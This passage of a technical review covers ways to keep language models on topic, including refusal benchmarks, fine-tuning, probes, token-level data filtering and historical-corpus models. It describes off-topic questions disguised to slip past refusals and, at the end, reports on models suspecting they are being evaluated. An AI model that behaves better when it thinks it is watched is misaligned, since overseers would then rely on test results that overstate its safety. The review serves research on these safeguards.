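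They asked each agent 50 relevant questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from the MMLU exam. They then had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model disguise every off-topic question as something the agent might normally handle, without changing what it asked. The results below are percentages for questions in English:

| Model | Relevant questions answered | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised questions refused |
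|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

The two best closed models refused at least 95% of both kinds of off-topic question, but GPT-5 answered more than a third of the disguised ones. Across Llama-3.3, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, the average failure rate rose from 12% on plain questions to 83% on disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 70.72%, but that is the fall in the refusal rate in percentage points.)

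Answering one disguised off-topic question also made the models more likely to answer others. As the human-resources helper, Llama-3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions and 68.9% of disguised ones, far above its average for all agents. Once it had answered a disguised question in the conversation, those rates fell to 53.0% and 2.8%. Mistral still refused nearly all plain questions after such a failure, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%.

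A short reminder after the user's message sometimes helped a lot. When Lei and colleagues added an instruction to forget the preceding text and focus on the system prompt, Llama-3.3 refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still answered 98.3% of relevant ones. With the same reminder, Gemma-3 answered only 37.1% of relevant questions. The relevant questions were plainly worded, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent would refuse legitimate questions that are long or oddly phrased. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

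A deployer can also fine-tune the model to refuse requests outside its domain. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of doing this with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained one version to do language tasks, such as summarising and judging the sentiment of reviews, and to reject mathematics and programming. They trained a second version to do the reverse. They then tested both on general question answering and everyday requests, which neither had been trained on.

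Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to reply "I cannot answer that" to unwanted requests, and preference training rewarded it for choosing that reply over a real answer. Circuit breakers are a form of fine-tuning that pushes the model's internal vectors for unwanted requests away from their usual direction, which disrupts the answer. A probe leaves the model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its internal vectors to decide whether to accept a request. The table shows the percentage of off-topic requests that each method rejected:

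| Method | Language version, trained kinds | Language version, new kinds | Maths version, trained kinds | Maths version, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 70 | 42 | 33 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning to refuse | 95 | 28 | 99 | 52 |
| Preference training | 100 | 54 | 100 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 100 | 79 | 100 | 96 |
| Probe | 100 | 91 | 100 | 93 |

Every method also used the system prompt. In the language version, fine-tuning nearly eliminated answers to the kinds of request it had covered, but the model rejected fewer new kinds than it had with the prompt alone. It had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than to stay within its assigned tasks. Fine-tuning worked much better when the training set included more kinds of requests to refuse. The probe generalised best, but it also rejected 19% of the requests that the language version was supposed to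 answer.

Yunis and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal vectors. Fine-tuning and preference training had changed these mainly for the last few tokens of a request, whereas circuit breakers had changed them throughout. This fits the idea that refusal training leaves most of the original processing in place and redirects only the final step, so a prompt that avoids the redirection can still get an answer.

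A separate classifier can detect off-topic requests without any change to the main model. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes one that compares the user's message with the system prompt and flags messages outside the system's purpose. The paper distinguishes off-topic requests from jailbreaks, which seek harmful content, because an off-topic request may be innocent.

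Such classifiers can be hard to get right for a narrow commercial subject. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to detect off-topic queries to a JPMorgan chatbot that answers questions about a cash-management product. They trained it on 250 real queries and 250 synthetic off-topic ones, then tested it on 200 real queries, of which 46 were off-topic. It classified 76% correctly, compared with 72% for GPT-5.2 working from a prompt, but accepting every query would have scored 77%.

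Together, the F1 and accuracy scores imply that the trained classifier caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 24 of the other 154. GPT-5.2 caught only about two of the 46. A model that capable can surely recognise a question that has nothing to do with banking, so many of the 46 were probably borderline, and whether they counted as off-topic depended on details of the bank's policy that the prompt may not have conveyed.

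All these methods leave the model's knowledge in place. So does VALID, although it adds a mathematical bound on each forbidden text.

### Removing a subject from the training data

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep broadly trained models from learning one subject. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and wanted the models to remain good at everything else, including biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, with an updated GPT-2 design, on FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages.

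Developers who filter training data usually drop whole documents. This can miss a lot of text that they want to remove, because a model can learn from short passages in other documents. GPT-2's training pages were in English, but some contained a sentence or two of French, and the model learned some basic French from them. In FineWeb-Edu, about 77% of documents contained at least one medical token. A document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were about medicine. Dropping them would remove a lot of non-medical text and still leave medical passages in the remaining documents.

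Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They applied it to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and used Claude models to describe the features and pick out the 600 medical ones. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features were strongly active on it. They then spread the label to any neighbouring token on which a medical feature was active at all, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

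Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the procedure's labels to train a classifier that needs less. The classifier uses two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, because the words after "virus" may be needed to tell whether a passage is about disease or computers.

They then tried two ways of filtering. In loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never receives the original.

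To measure the effect, they asked how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = compute used for the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, removing tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents. The token-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as poorly as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

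That ordinary model would have an estimated 22 million parameters. Larger models in this series also trained on proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters, and 1.8 billion divided by the square root of 7,000 is about 22 million. This is below the main series, which starts at 61 million, so the exact slowdown depends on how loss behaves in very small models. That uncertainty is much too small to explain the difference between the two methods.

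Both methods became more effective as the models grew. With more compute, an unfiltered model learns more medicine from its training data, while a filtered model has little medical text to learn from. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if much larger models can learn from the few medical passages that filtering misses. Their experiments did not include models that large.

The filtered models also did badly at answering medical questions, scoring near chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. They showed no noticeable loss on science outside biology and medicine or on non-science subjects. Token filtering made correct answers to common health questions at least ten times rarer, as judged by Claude. (The paper's text gives a factor of 10 and one of its captions 20.) The model trained with removal had not learned the medical meaning of "cold". When asked how to tell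 a cold from Covid, it wrote about a lack of heat and gave temperatures in degrees.

Attempts to restore knowledge give the most direct evidence of whether it is absent or suppressed. Rathi and Radford took an ordinary trained model and applied RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal vectors for a chosen subject. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered ones on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the model trained with token removal. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model predicted medical text worse than the token-removal model, which alone would have suggested that RMU was the stronger restriction, but it recovered most of its ability within a few steps.

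After being trained to refuse health questions and answer others, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of general questions. Filtering could have made this refusal training harder, since a model that has learned nothing about medicine may not recognise a medical question. The model trained on filtered documents, however, refused general questions almost as often as health questions.

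Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model only has to separate familiar from unfamiliar text. In support, they found that filtered models could still distinguish medicine from other subjects but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A deployer could therefore combine the two methods to make a filtered model decline questions about the subject it never learned, but could not easily make it refuse some kinds of medical question and answer others.

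Token filtering works best when it starts early and the labels are accurate. It was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training, and randomly reversing even a small share of the labels also made it considerably less effective. Rathi and Radford found, however, that a developer can make up for a weak classifier by setting it to remove text much more readily and training a larger model, although this somewhat reduces performance on other subjects.

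Token filtering removes a subject from a broad corpus, so a developer who can name the forbidden subject could use it. It is also less suited to restricting a model to one subject, as single-domain training does. A health service that wanted only health answers would have to name and remove nearly every other subject, and the remaining corpus might be too narrow to produce a capable model.

### Models trained only on historical text

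A corpus limited by date can still cover many subjects, such as law, science, cookery and fiction, but it should contain nothing written after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues, for example, trained TypewriterLM on text from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions published before 1931. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small models on Polish text, most of it from periodicals.

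| Model | Parameters | Corpus | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Up to 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1700–1913 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | 47, 107 and 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens | 1800–1918 |

Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages, with the same architecture and amount of compute. The comparison is a form of controlled rearing at a much larger scale than the GPT-2 experiments. The twin did better overall on standard tests, mostly because of knowledge questions, but the two models were similar on core language understanding and numeracy. Leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

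Some of the remaining gap may be due to scan quality rather than the period of the text. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that training on text from conventional scanning software was 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple clean-up rules raised this to 70%. The twin's training text differs from talkie's in date, subject matter and cleanliness, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

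### Checking for later knowledge

Each team had to keep later text out of its corpus, and each found that some got through. Levine and colleagues built a classifier that looks for short word sequences typical of later periods and used it to discard documents, but the finished model could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A model from the same family could also name the US president of 1936. The announcement attributes that answer to an earlier 7-billion-parameter version in one place and to the 13-billion-parameter model in another.

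They also scored talkie on descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events, in bits per byte, where a higher score means the text is less likely under the model. The average rose for events after 1930, most clearly in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This is a useful check on the corpus as a whole, but an average over thousands of events can hide a few that the model has learned about.

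Luo and colleagues made a similar measurement with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and then asked the models about the events directly. A Gemini model judged whether each answer contained correct information that was not already in the question. The strict test also required the right year. The table gives the percentage of events that passed each test:

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, lenient |
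|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| talkie, instruction-tuned | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The low leak rates do not rule out later text in the training corpus, because a model that correctly recalls only 6% of events from its own period would probably recall few later ones even if they were in its corpus. Talkie failed the strict test on every later event, though its developers had already found that it could describe some of them.

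Instruction tuning also raised talkie's strict score on earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5%, so the base model had evidently learned much more than it could produce when asked. A leak test on a base model can therefore miss knowledge that later training will bring out. Refusal training poses the same problem for deployers.

TypewriterLM could describe the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to misdated volumes in the library catalogue. For a journal or other series, the catalogue sometimes gave only the year of the first issue, so later volumes had passed the date filter. The filters that removed library stamps and web addresses could not have caught these volumes, because they were genuine and only their catalogue dates were wrong.

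Kocur checked the Polish corpus before training and found that apparent signs of later text were often misleading. "Stalin" appeared as an ordinary surname in the press of 1914, and the Polish word for aeroplane was in use by 1918. In one encyclopaedia, the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. A notice from 1908 mentioned 1968 because a loan was due to run until then. The final rules combined suspicious words and dates with spelling, since printers in the period often used *-cya* where later Polish has *-cja*.

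Even after this, between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus by size was later text, mostly modern translations that the library had classified by the period of the original work. Such a translation may contain no modern facts, so whether it counts as a leak depends on whether the researcher wants to exclude later knowledge or later language.

Kocur then compared words from the period with words that came into use after 1918, placed in matched sentences. The largest model's loss was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words, a gap that two modern Polish models did not show. For a ten-byte word, that is 31 bits, which makes the later word about two billion times less likely. A guide model is useful because of this property, which here comes from a corpus thousands of times larger than the Shakespeare file. However, the property applies to unfamiliar words, and an off-topic answer can consist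 entirely of familiar ones.

### Abilities from outside the corpus

Talkie can write a few very simple Python programs, even though Python did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of historical and modern models on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They put several randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at every exercise. The historical models solved far fewer exercises than the modern ones, but they improved steadily with scale.

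Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one exercise, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. Its answer was the encoding function with the plus sign changed to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That is possible, but a model that copied the example and varied a character or two might also find the answer in 100 attempts. Recording how often talkie made that change, compared with other small changes, would help to distinguish these explanations.

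The leaks also make the result slightly less certain. Levine and colleagues describe historical models as free of test contamination by construction, but that depends on the filters, and some later text got into the corpus. Still, it is more likely that talkie learned arithmetic, ciphers and how to continue a pattern from text of its own period, and that the examples supplied the notation.

A model may still be able to handle a subject that was left out of its training corpus. A broad corpus can teach general skills, and a user can provide the missing facts or examples in the prompt. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which document filtering failed because the model could still use forbidden information when it was in the prompt. They recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

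An experiment with TinyShakespeare could not have shown this. The file has roughly 370,000 tokens, at about three characters per token, and talkie's corpus is about 700,000 times larger. If a model trained on the plays cannot use tax rules placed in its prompt, the cause may be the narrow subject, the small amount of text, or both. A model trained on tens of billions of tokens of medical writing would have learned about percentages, dates, forms and insurance payments. It might well be able to complete a tax return if the user pasted in the instructions, although none of these studies tested such a model.

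A guide model never receives the prompt, so this attack would not work on it directly. But a guide trained on that much medical text might also give higher likelihoods to ordinary financial sentences, which would loosen the certified bounds.

Unfamiliar wording can also make a restricted model seem less able than it is. Luo and colleagues took a test of everyday common sense, kept the questions that did not depend on modern life and rewrote some of them in older English. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%, so most of the gap came from the language of the test. Similarly, a deployer who tested a medical model with tax questions in ordinary financial English could underestimate how well it would answer the same questions in clinical language.

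### How instruction tuning brings modern text back

A base model only continues text, so researchers who want to talk to a historical model have to tune it to follow instructions. The usual examples for this tuning come from modern people or chatbots and would bring back the modern material that the cutoff kept out.

Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and guides to letter-writing. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's responses to a range of synthetic prompts, and trained talkie towards the responses judged better. Claude's average rating of talkie's instruction-following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last round of training used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

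This gave a modern chatbot influence over what counts as a good answer, and the 7-billion-parameter version ended up writing in numbered lists, like a web article. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope to use historical models as judges in future. The large gain in recall after tuning is harder to interpret for the same reason. Most of it probably reflects knowledge from the old texts that the base model could not express, but the conversations with Claude could also have added some facts.

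Luo and colleagues used a much stricter method for TypewriterLM. They built each training answer from a passage published before 1914, and a program rejected any answer containing a word that was not in the passage, apart from common function words such as "the". Numbers also had to come from the passage. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and human reviewers checked these for knowledge from 1914 or later. TypewriterLM then learned from these examples to write its own questions. After another language model filtered the results, this added 287,860 question-answer pairs.

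This keeps modern words out of the answers, but modern models still chose which examples to keep and influenced the kind of question TypewriterLM learned to answer. The restriction may also have made the answers worse. In a comparison judged by a modern GPT model, the version of TypewriterLM tuned on the small set won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900. GPT-1900 is a historical model less than half the size of TypewriterLM, trained on unrestricted answers from a modern chatbot. The judge may have favoured the more modern style, so the result does not show which model gave the better answers for its period.

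## Which findings carry over to large pre-trained models

Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin to compare with talkie, but few groups can afford to train a 13-billion-parameter model twice. Most controlled experiments on training data will therefore keep using small models, and only some of their results will apply to models like Llama and Gemma. VALID's bound holds at any model size because it is a theorem, whereas the accuracy of a guide model is measured and may change with the models involved. Some behaviour occurs only in large models, so it has to be studied in them.

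### Four ways a small experiment can mislead

Suppose a researcher wants to know how Llama would score tax advice if Meta had trained it only on medical text. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, write the answer to such a question as

effect = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

Here ψ is Meta's training recipe, including the architecture, the data and the random seeds. The treatment a removes everything except medicine, ∅ means no change, and the outcome y is the log-likelihood of the tax advice. E is the average over repeated training runs. Only a few companies could run this experiment, so researchers approximate it with cheaper ones. König and colleagues group the ways these approximations can fail under four types of validity, adapted from the social sciences.

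Two seeds are too few to estimate the difference on object tracking reliably. Vaira and colleagues' simplest *Britannica* model led by 3 points with one seed and trailed by 6.5 with the other. The average difference is −1.75 points, but the 95% confidence interval extends about 60 points in each direction. If that spread between seeds is typical, reducing the standard error to 1.5 points would take about 20 pairs of runs.

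Internal validity is about whether the treatment, here narrow training, caused the difference. The CharTask specialist did worse than the generalist, but it was also much smaller and had less training data, so narrow training may not be the reason.

GPT-2 small has much more difficulty with shuffled English than with ordinary English. Jia and colleagues found that most gaps of this kind shrink in models with billions of parameters, so the effect is real but its size does not carry over to larger models.

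Construct validity is whether an experiment measures what the researcher meant to study. An operator wants to know how often a chatbot's own off-topic replies get past the filter, but Emde and colleagues mostly scored answers from a dataset, which the medical system filtered much more accurately than Llama's replies.

König and colleagues consider external validity the main risk for proxy models, by which they mean scaled-down versions of a large model that follow the same recipe. Training more small models cannot remove this risk, so someone has to train at a larger scale and check whether the findings hold.

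### Evidence that small models predict larger ones

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of 40 to 760 million parameters to test whether a text collection that gave a small model a lower loss than another collection did the same for the largest model. They trained each size on ten collections. Six each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and automatic methods had selected the other four to suit particular tasks. Khaddaj and colleagues then measured the models' losses on six test sets.

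It usually did. Losses of the 57-million-parameter models closely tracked those of the 760-million-parameter models, although the small models used 175 times less compute. (The difference in compute is much greater than the difference in size because larger models also trained on proportionally more text.)

The losses tracked each other even on tests where the small models' accuracy was no better than guessing. One was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. Loss can improve when accuracy doesn't, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first. If better training data raises the probability of the correct ending from 5% to 15% while a wrong one stays at 60%, the loss improves but the model still gets the question wrong. Researchers who find no ability in a small model should therefore check its loss before giving up on the model.

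The match was weaker for the smallest models, which had 40 million parameters and used 1/370 of the compute of the largest. It held on four test sets but failed on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both require specific answers to factual questions. The Shakespeare guide is smaller still, with 33.7 million parameters, nearly all of them embeddings. Llama-3-8B has about ten times as many parameters as the largest model in the study.

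Choosing individual training documents was harder than comparing whole collections. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to select training data for a 760-million-parameter model. The selected data always beat a random selection, but the benefit began to shrink when the small model used a quarter of the large one's compute. Ten collections from very different sources are probably easy to rank, and close alternatives are a harder test.

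### Where the predictions fail

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared 23 training datasets, many of which differed only in how the text had been mixed, filtered or deduplicated. They ranked the datasets by the loss of small models, all trained with the same settings. For the larger models, they tuned the settings separately for each dataset, as a company would. They completed more than 20,000 training runs in all.

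With the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between small and large models' orderings of datasets was below 0.75, where 1 means an identical order. For GPT-2 small, the usual rate was 0.0003, the same as in the Shakespeare guide. Choosing data by the small models' ranking could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 above the best available, which means a perplexity at least 28% higher. In one comparison, a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the order of a dataset and a more strictly deduplicated version of it.

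Wang and colleagues explain the reversals by looking at a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where g is the gradient on the training data, g_val is the gradient on the validation data, and H describes how the validation loss curves. The first term is large when a step that helps with the training text also helps with the validation text. The second grows with the square of the learning rate, so it matters little when the steps are tiny.

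Suppose the loss changes by −3η + 20η² for dataset A and −2η + 5η² for dataset B, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.028 and B by 0.0195, so A looks better. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so B looks better even though the data are the same.

They fix this by training the small models with a learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.000001. The rank correlations then rose above 0.92 for all three small architectures they tested. This is useful for choosing training data, but a model trained at such a low rate has probably learned too little to be a good guide or subject for studying behaviour.

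The problem also affects experiments that compare corpora using one fixed set of training settings. Feng and colleagues' models scored almost the same on grammar whether they were trained on child-directed speech, synthetic dialogues or Wikipedia, so a different learning rate could easily change their order. The BabyLM mixture's lead of more than 4 points over those three is a more reliable result, though trying a few learning rates for each corpus would strengthen it.

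Rankings can change again when developers fine-tune the models. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of text, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions. For each of 20 benchmarks, they correlated the mixtures' accuracy before fine-tuning with their accuracy afterwards. The average correlation was 0.49 for the smaller models and 0.59 for the larger ones, so accuracy before fine-tuning is an uncertain guide to accuracy afterwards. At the smaller size, two benchmarks had correlations of about −0.3. These may be due to chance, because with only nine mixtures a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to be clearly different from zero.

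Fan and colleagues also found that benchmarks meant to test the same ability tended to improve together in the larger models, but in the smaller models a mixture that improved one often worsened others.

Predictions are more reliable when only model size changes. König and colleagues cite DeepSeek, which accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also cite DeepSeek's finding that the fitted scaling law changes with the composition of the training data. An accurate prediction for one data mixture therefore gives little assurance about predictions for another.

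### Many passes over one corpus

A small model trained on Shakespeare differs from a large pre-trained model in how it is trained as well as in size. Emde and colleagues scheduled 300 passes over the plays. Developers of large models usually pre-train on a huge, mixed collection of text and go through most of it only once.

The Shakespeare guide's full schedule covers about 111 million tokens, at roughly 370,000 tokens per pass. That is 141 tokens for each parameter in its transformer blocks, or seven times the ratio of 20 that Wang and colleagues mostly used. But the plays contain fewer than half as many tokens as the blocks have parameters, so the guide is trained heavily on very little text, unlike models of any size trained with the usual recipe.

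The number of passes over the training data matters most for claims about memorisation. Privacy researchers often fine-tune a pre-trained model on some text for several passes and then test how much of it an attacker could recover. König and colleagues argue that this overstates the risk for text that appeared once in pre-training, because repetition increases memorisation and a model usually forgets examples it saw early in a single pass. A model trained for 300 passes over the plays is a more extreme case, so the share of them it can reproduce would be a poor estimate of how much of a web page Llama has memorised.

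The model in the Shakespeare guide also has no natural larger version. A proper series of proxy models uses a fixed rule to set how much text each size trains on. Shakespeare's complete works fill only 4.6 megabytes, so a model 100 times larger would have to repeat them even more often or train on other authors too.

Researchers could test the effect of repetition on medical text, because far more of it exists than the PubMedQA training set contains. They could train models of several sizes on 1 million tokens for 300 passes and on 300 million tokens for one pass, so that both versions process the same amount of text. If the difference between the versions stayed the same as the models grew, researchers could allow for it; otherwise, they could not treat a many-pass model as a small version of a one-pass model. Wang and colleagues studied only single-pass training and list the many-pass case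 as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is choosing a smaller sample for the small model, because with a tenth of the text and the same number of steps, each passage appears ten times as often.

### What pre-training on the task's own data shows

In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022), Krishna, Garg and colleagues directly tested how much a broad corpus contributes. They started with randomly initialised ELECTRA models of 14 million parameters, which learn by spotting words that another small network has substituted in a sentence. They pre-trained each model only on the text of one classification dataset, then fine-tuned it on the same text with its labels, a procedure called self-pretraining. For comparison, they fine-tuned an off-the-shelf ELECTRA pre-trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of books.

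Self-pretraining won on seven of the ten datasets. With the larger RoBERTa model, it won on five. The table gives ELECTRA's accuracy, in percent, on five of the datasets:

| Task | No pre-training | Same amount of Wikipedia | The task's own text | Off-the-shelf model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 91.75 | 93.51 | 94.34 | 93.72 |
| Topic of a forum question | 61.94 | 64.37 | 65.26 | 64.55 |
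| Whether two sentences mean the same | 50.00 | 97.42 | 97.53 | 97.30 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 65.49 | 78.64 | 78.39 | 82.29 |
| Which linking phrase joins two sentences | 17.00 | 22.47 | 22.38 | 24.55 |

Narrow pre-training won seven comparisons, all by less than one point, and lost three, two of them by 2 to 4 points. The win count therefore overstates its advantage over broad pre-training. The more important result is that their scores were close even though the off-the-shelf model had trained on roughly 10 to 500 times as much text.

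Pre-training on the task's own text beat pre-training on an equal amount of Wikipedia (the Wikipedia column) on eight of the ten datasets, but usually by little. Most of the gain came from pre-training on ordinary text, and the choice of subject added a small amount. Broader pre-training text helped more on harder tasks. On question answering, name recognition and commonsense reasoning, self-pretraining gave only about 40–80% of the off-the-shelf model's improvement.

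Even when their accuracy was similar, a self-pretrained model and an off-the-shelf one made mistakes on different examples more often than two models with the same kind of pre-training did, so they had not learned the same things. Swapping one for the other could therefore leave the overall score unchanged but change which users get wrong answers.

Later work supports part of this result. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) repeated a 2024 study by Amos and colleagues on tasks with very long inputs. Pre-training for 200 passes over a task's own data raised accuracy from 65% to 89% on text classification and from 40% to 56% on nested list operations. Some of the gain remained when the pre-training data came from a different task. In one-layer models, copying only the pre-trained query and key matrices accounted for the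 improvement. Apparently, labels alone provide too little information for the attention mechanism to learn which parts of the input belong together, and predicting hidden parts of the input provides the missing information.

Coser and colleagues used five seeds for the attention experiments, which were on image tasks, but only one for the text and list experiments. The 24-point gain on text is larger than the difference a change of seed typically makes, though a second run would have been reassuring.

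The advantage of self-pretraining over random weights has therefore held up. Coser and colleagues did not compare self-pretraining with broad pre-training, and today's pre-trained models are much stronger than the ELECTRA of 2022, so the seven wins out of ten shouldn't be assumed to hold today. Most of these experiments trained classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and none trained a model to write its own answers. Even the smallest of Krishna and colleagues' ten classification datasets had about 25 times as much text as TinyShakespeare. The results don't show that a model trained only on medical text could write good medical answers.

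### Theorems that hold at any size

The proof behind VALID uses only probabilities and the acceptance test, so it would still hold if a model a hundred times larger replaced Llama-3-8B. The bound could become more or less useful, however.

If a new generalist model gives each token of a good medical answer a probability of 0.5 instead of the old model's 0.25, and the guide's probabilities stay the same, the log-likelihood ratio (base 2) rises by 1 per token. The deployer then has to raise the threshold k by 1 to keep accepting the answer. For a forbidden text of 20 tokens, this loosens the certified limit by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. The deployer therefore has to measure the false rejection rate and the certificates again after upgrading the generalist model.

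Many current models also write out private reasoning before they answer, which Llama-3-8B did not do in these experiments. The likelihood of the answer is then hard to compute, because the model could have reached the same answer through countless different lines of reasoning. The theorem can be extended to this case. Let r be the reasoning, and let the system accept an answer y of N tokens only if

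L(y | x, r) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

On any one attempt, the probability of returning y is the average of L(y | x, r) over the lines of reasoning that pass the test. Every term is below the limit, so the average is too, and T attempts multiply it by at most T, which gives the original bound. The bound covers only the answer, so the operator would have to keep the reasoning hidden. The test might also reject more good answers, since a model that has already settled on an answer in its reasoning may give the final wording a probability close to 1.

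The formula for the number of parameters in the GPT-2 design applies to models of any size, and a softmax gives every token a probability above zero in all of them. Neither result depends on how a model behaves after training.

### Effects that need measuring again

Most of the other findings are measurements of effects that can grow or shrink as models get larger. The penalty for most shuffled languages shrinks, whereas token filtering became more effective up to 1.8 billion parameters. Testing two or three small sizes can show a trend that a single size can't, but only a larger run can confirm that it continues.

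Guide models are a partial exception because deployers use them at the size researchers tested, so the results don't have to carry over to a larger guide. They still have to carry over to a new generalist model, different users and off-topic text the researchers did not sample. In the second domain-certification study, accuracy under a strict certificate collapsed even though the guide and Llama were the same as before, so a difference in scale did not cause the failure.

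### Behaviour that small models lack

König and colleagues point out that an ability that appears only above a certain model size cannot be studied in smaller models. For instance, a small model trained from scratch as a Shakespeare guide has no refusal training for an attacker to get around and no suppressed knowledge of tax to reveal, so experiments on it don't help explain how jailbreaks work.

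Some large models also suspect that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before their release, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will look safer in testing than it is in use.

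In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters which of 500 conversations came from tests and which from ordinary use. Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance. The best model had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Within a model family, instruction tuning raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in parameters raised it by only about 0.07. The guide models that Emde and colleagues trained have far fewer than 2 billion parameters and no instruction tuning.

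Even some of the positive results came from recognising a format. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts whose format no longer indicated their purpose, the best score was 0.622. The score for an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to chance. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, likewise found that smaller models rely on the format of a prompt, while larger ones often reason about the situation. A small model's reaction to multiple-choice layout could therefore be mistaken for a simpler form of a large model's reasoning about whether it is being tested.

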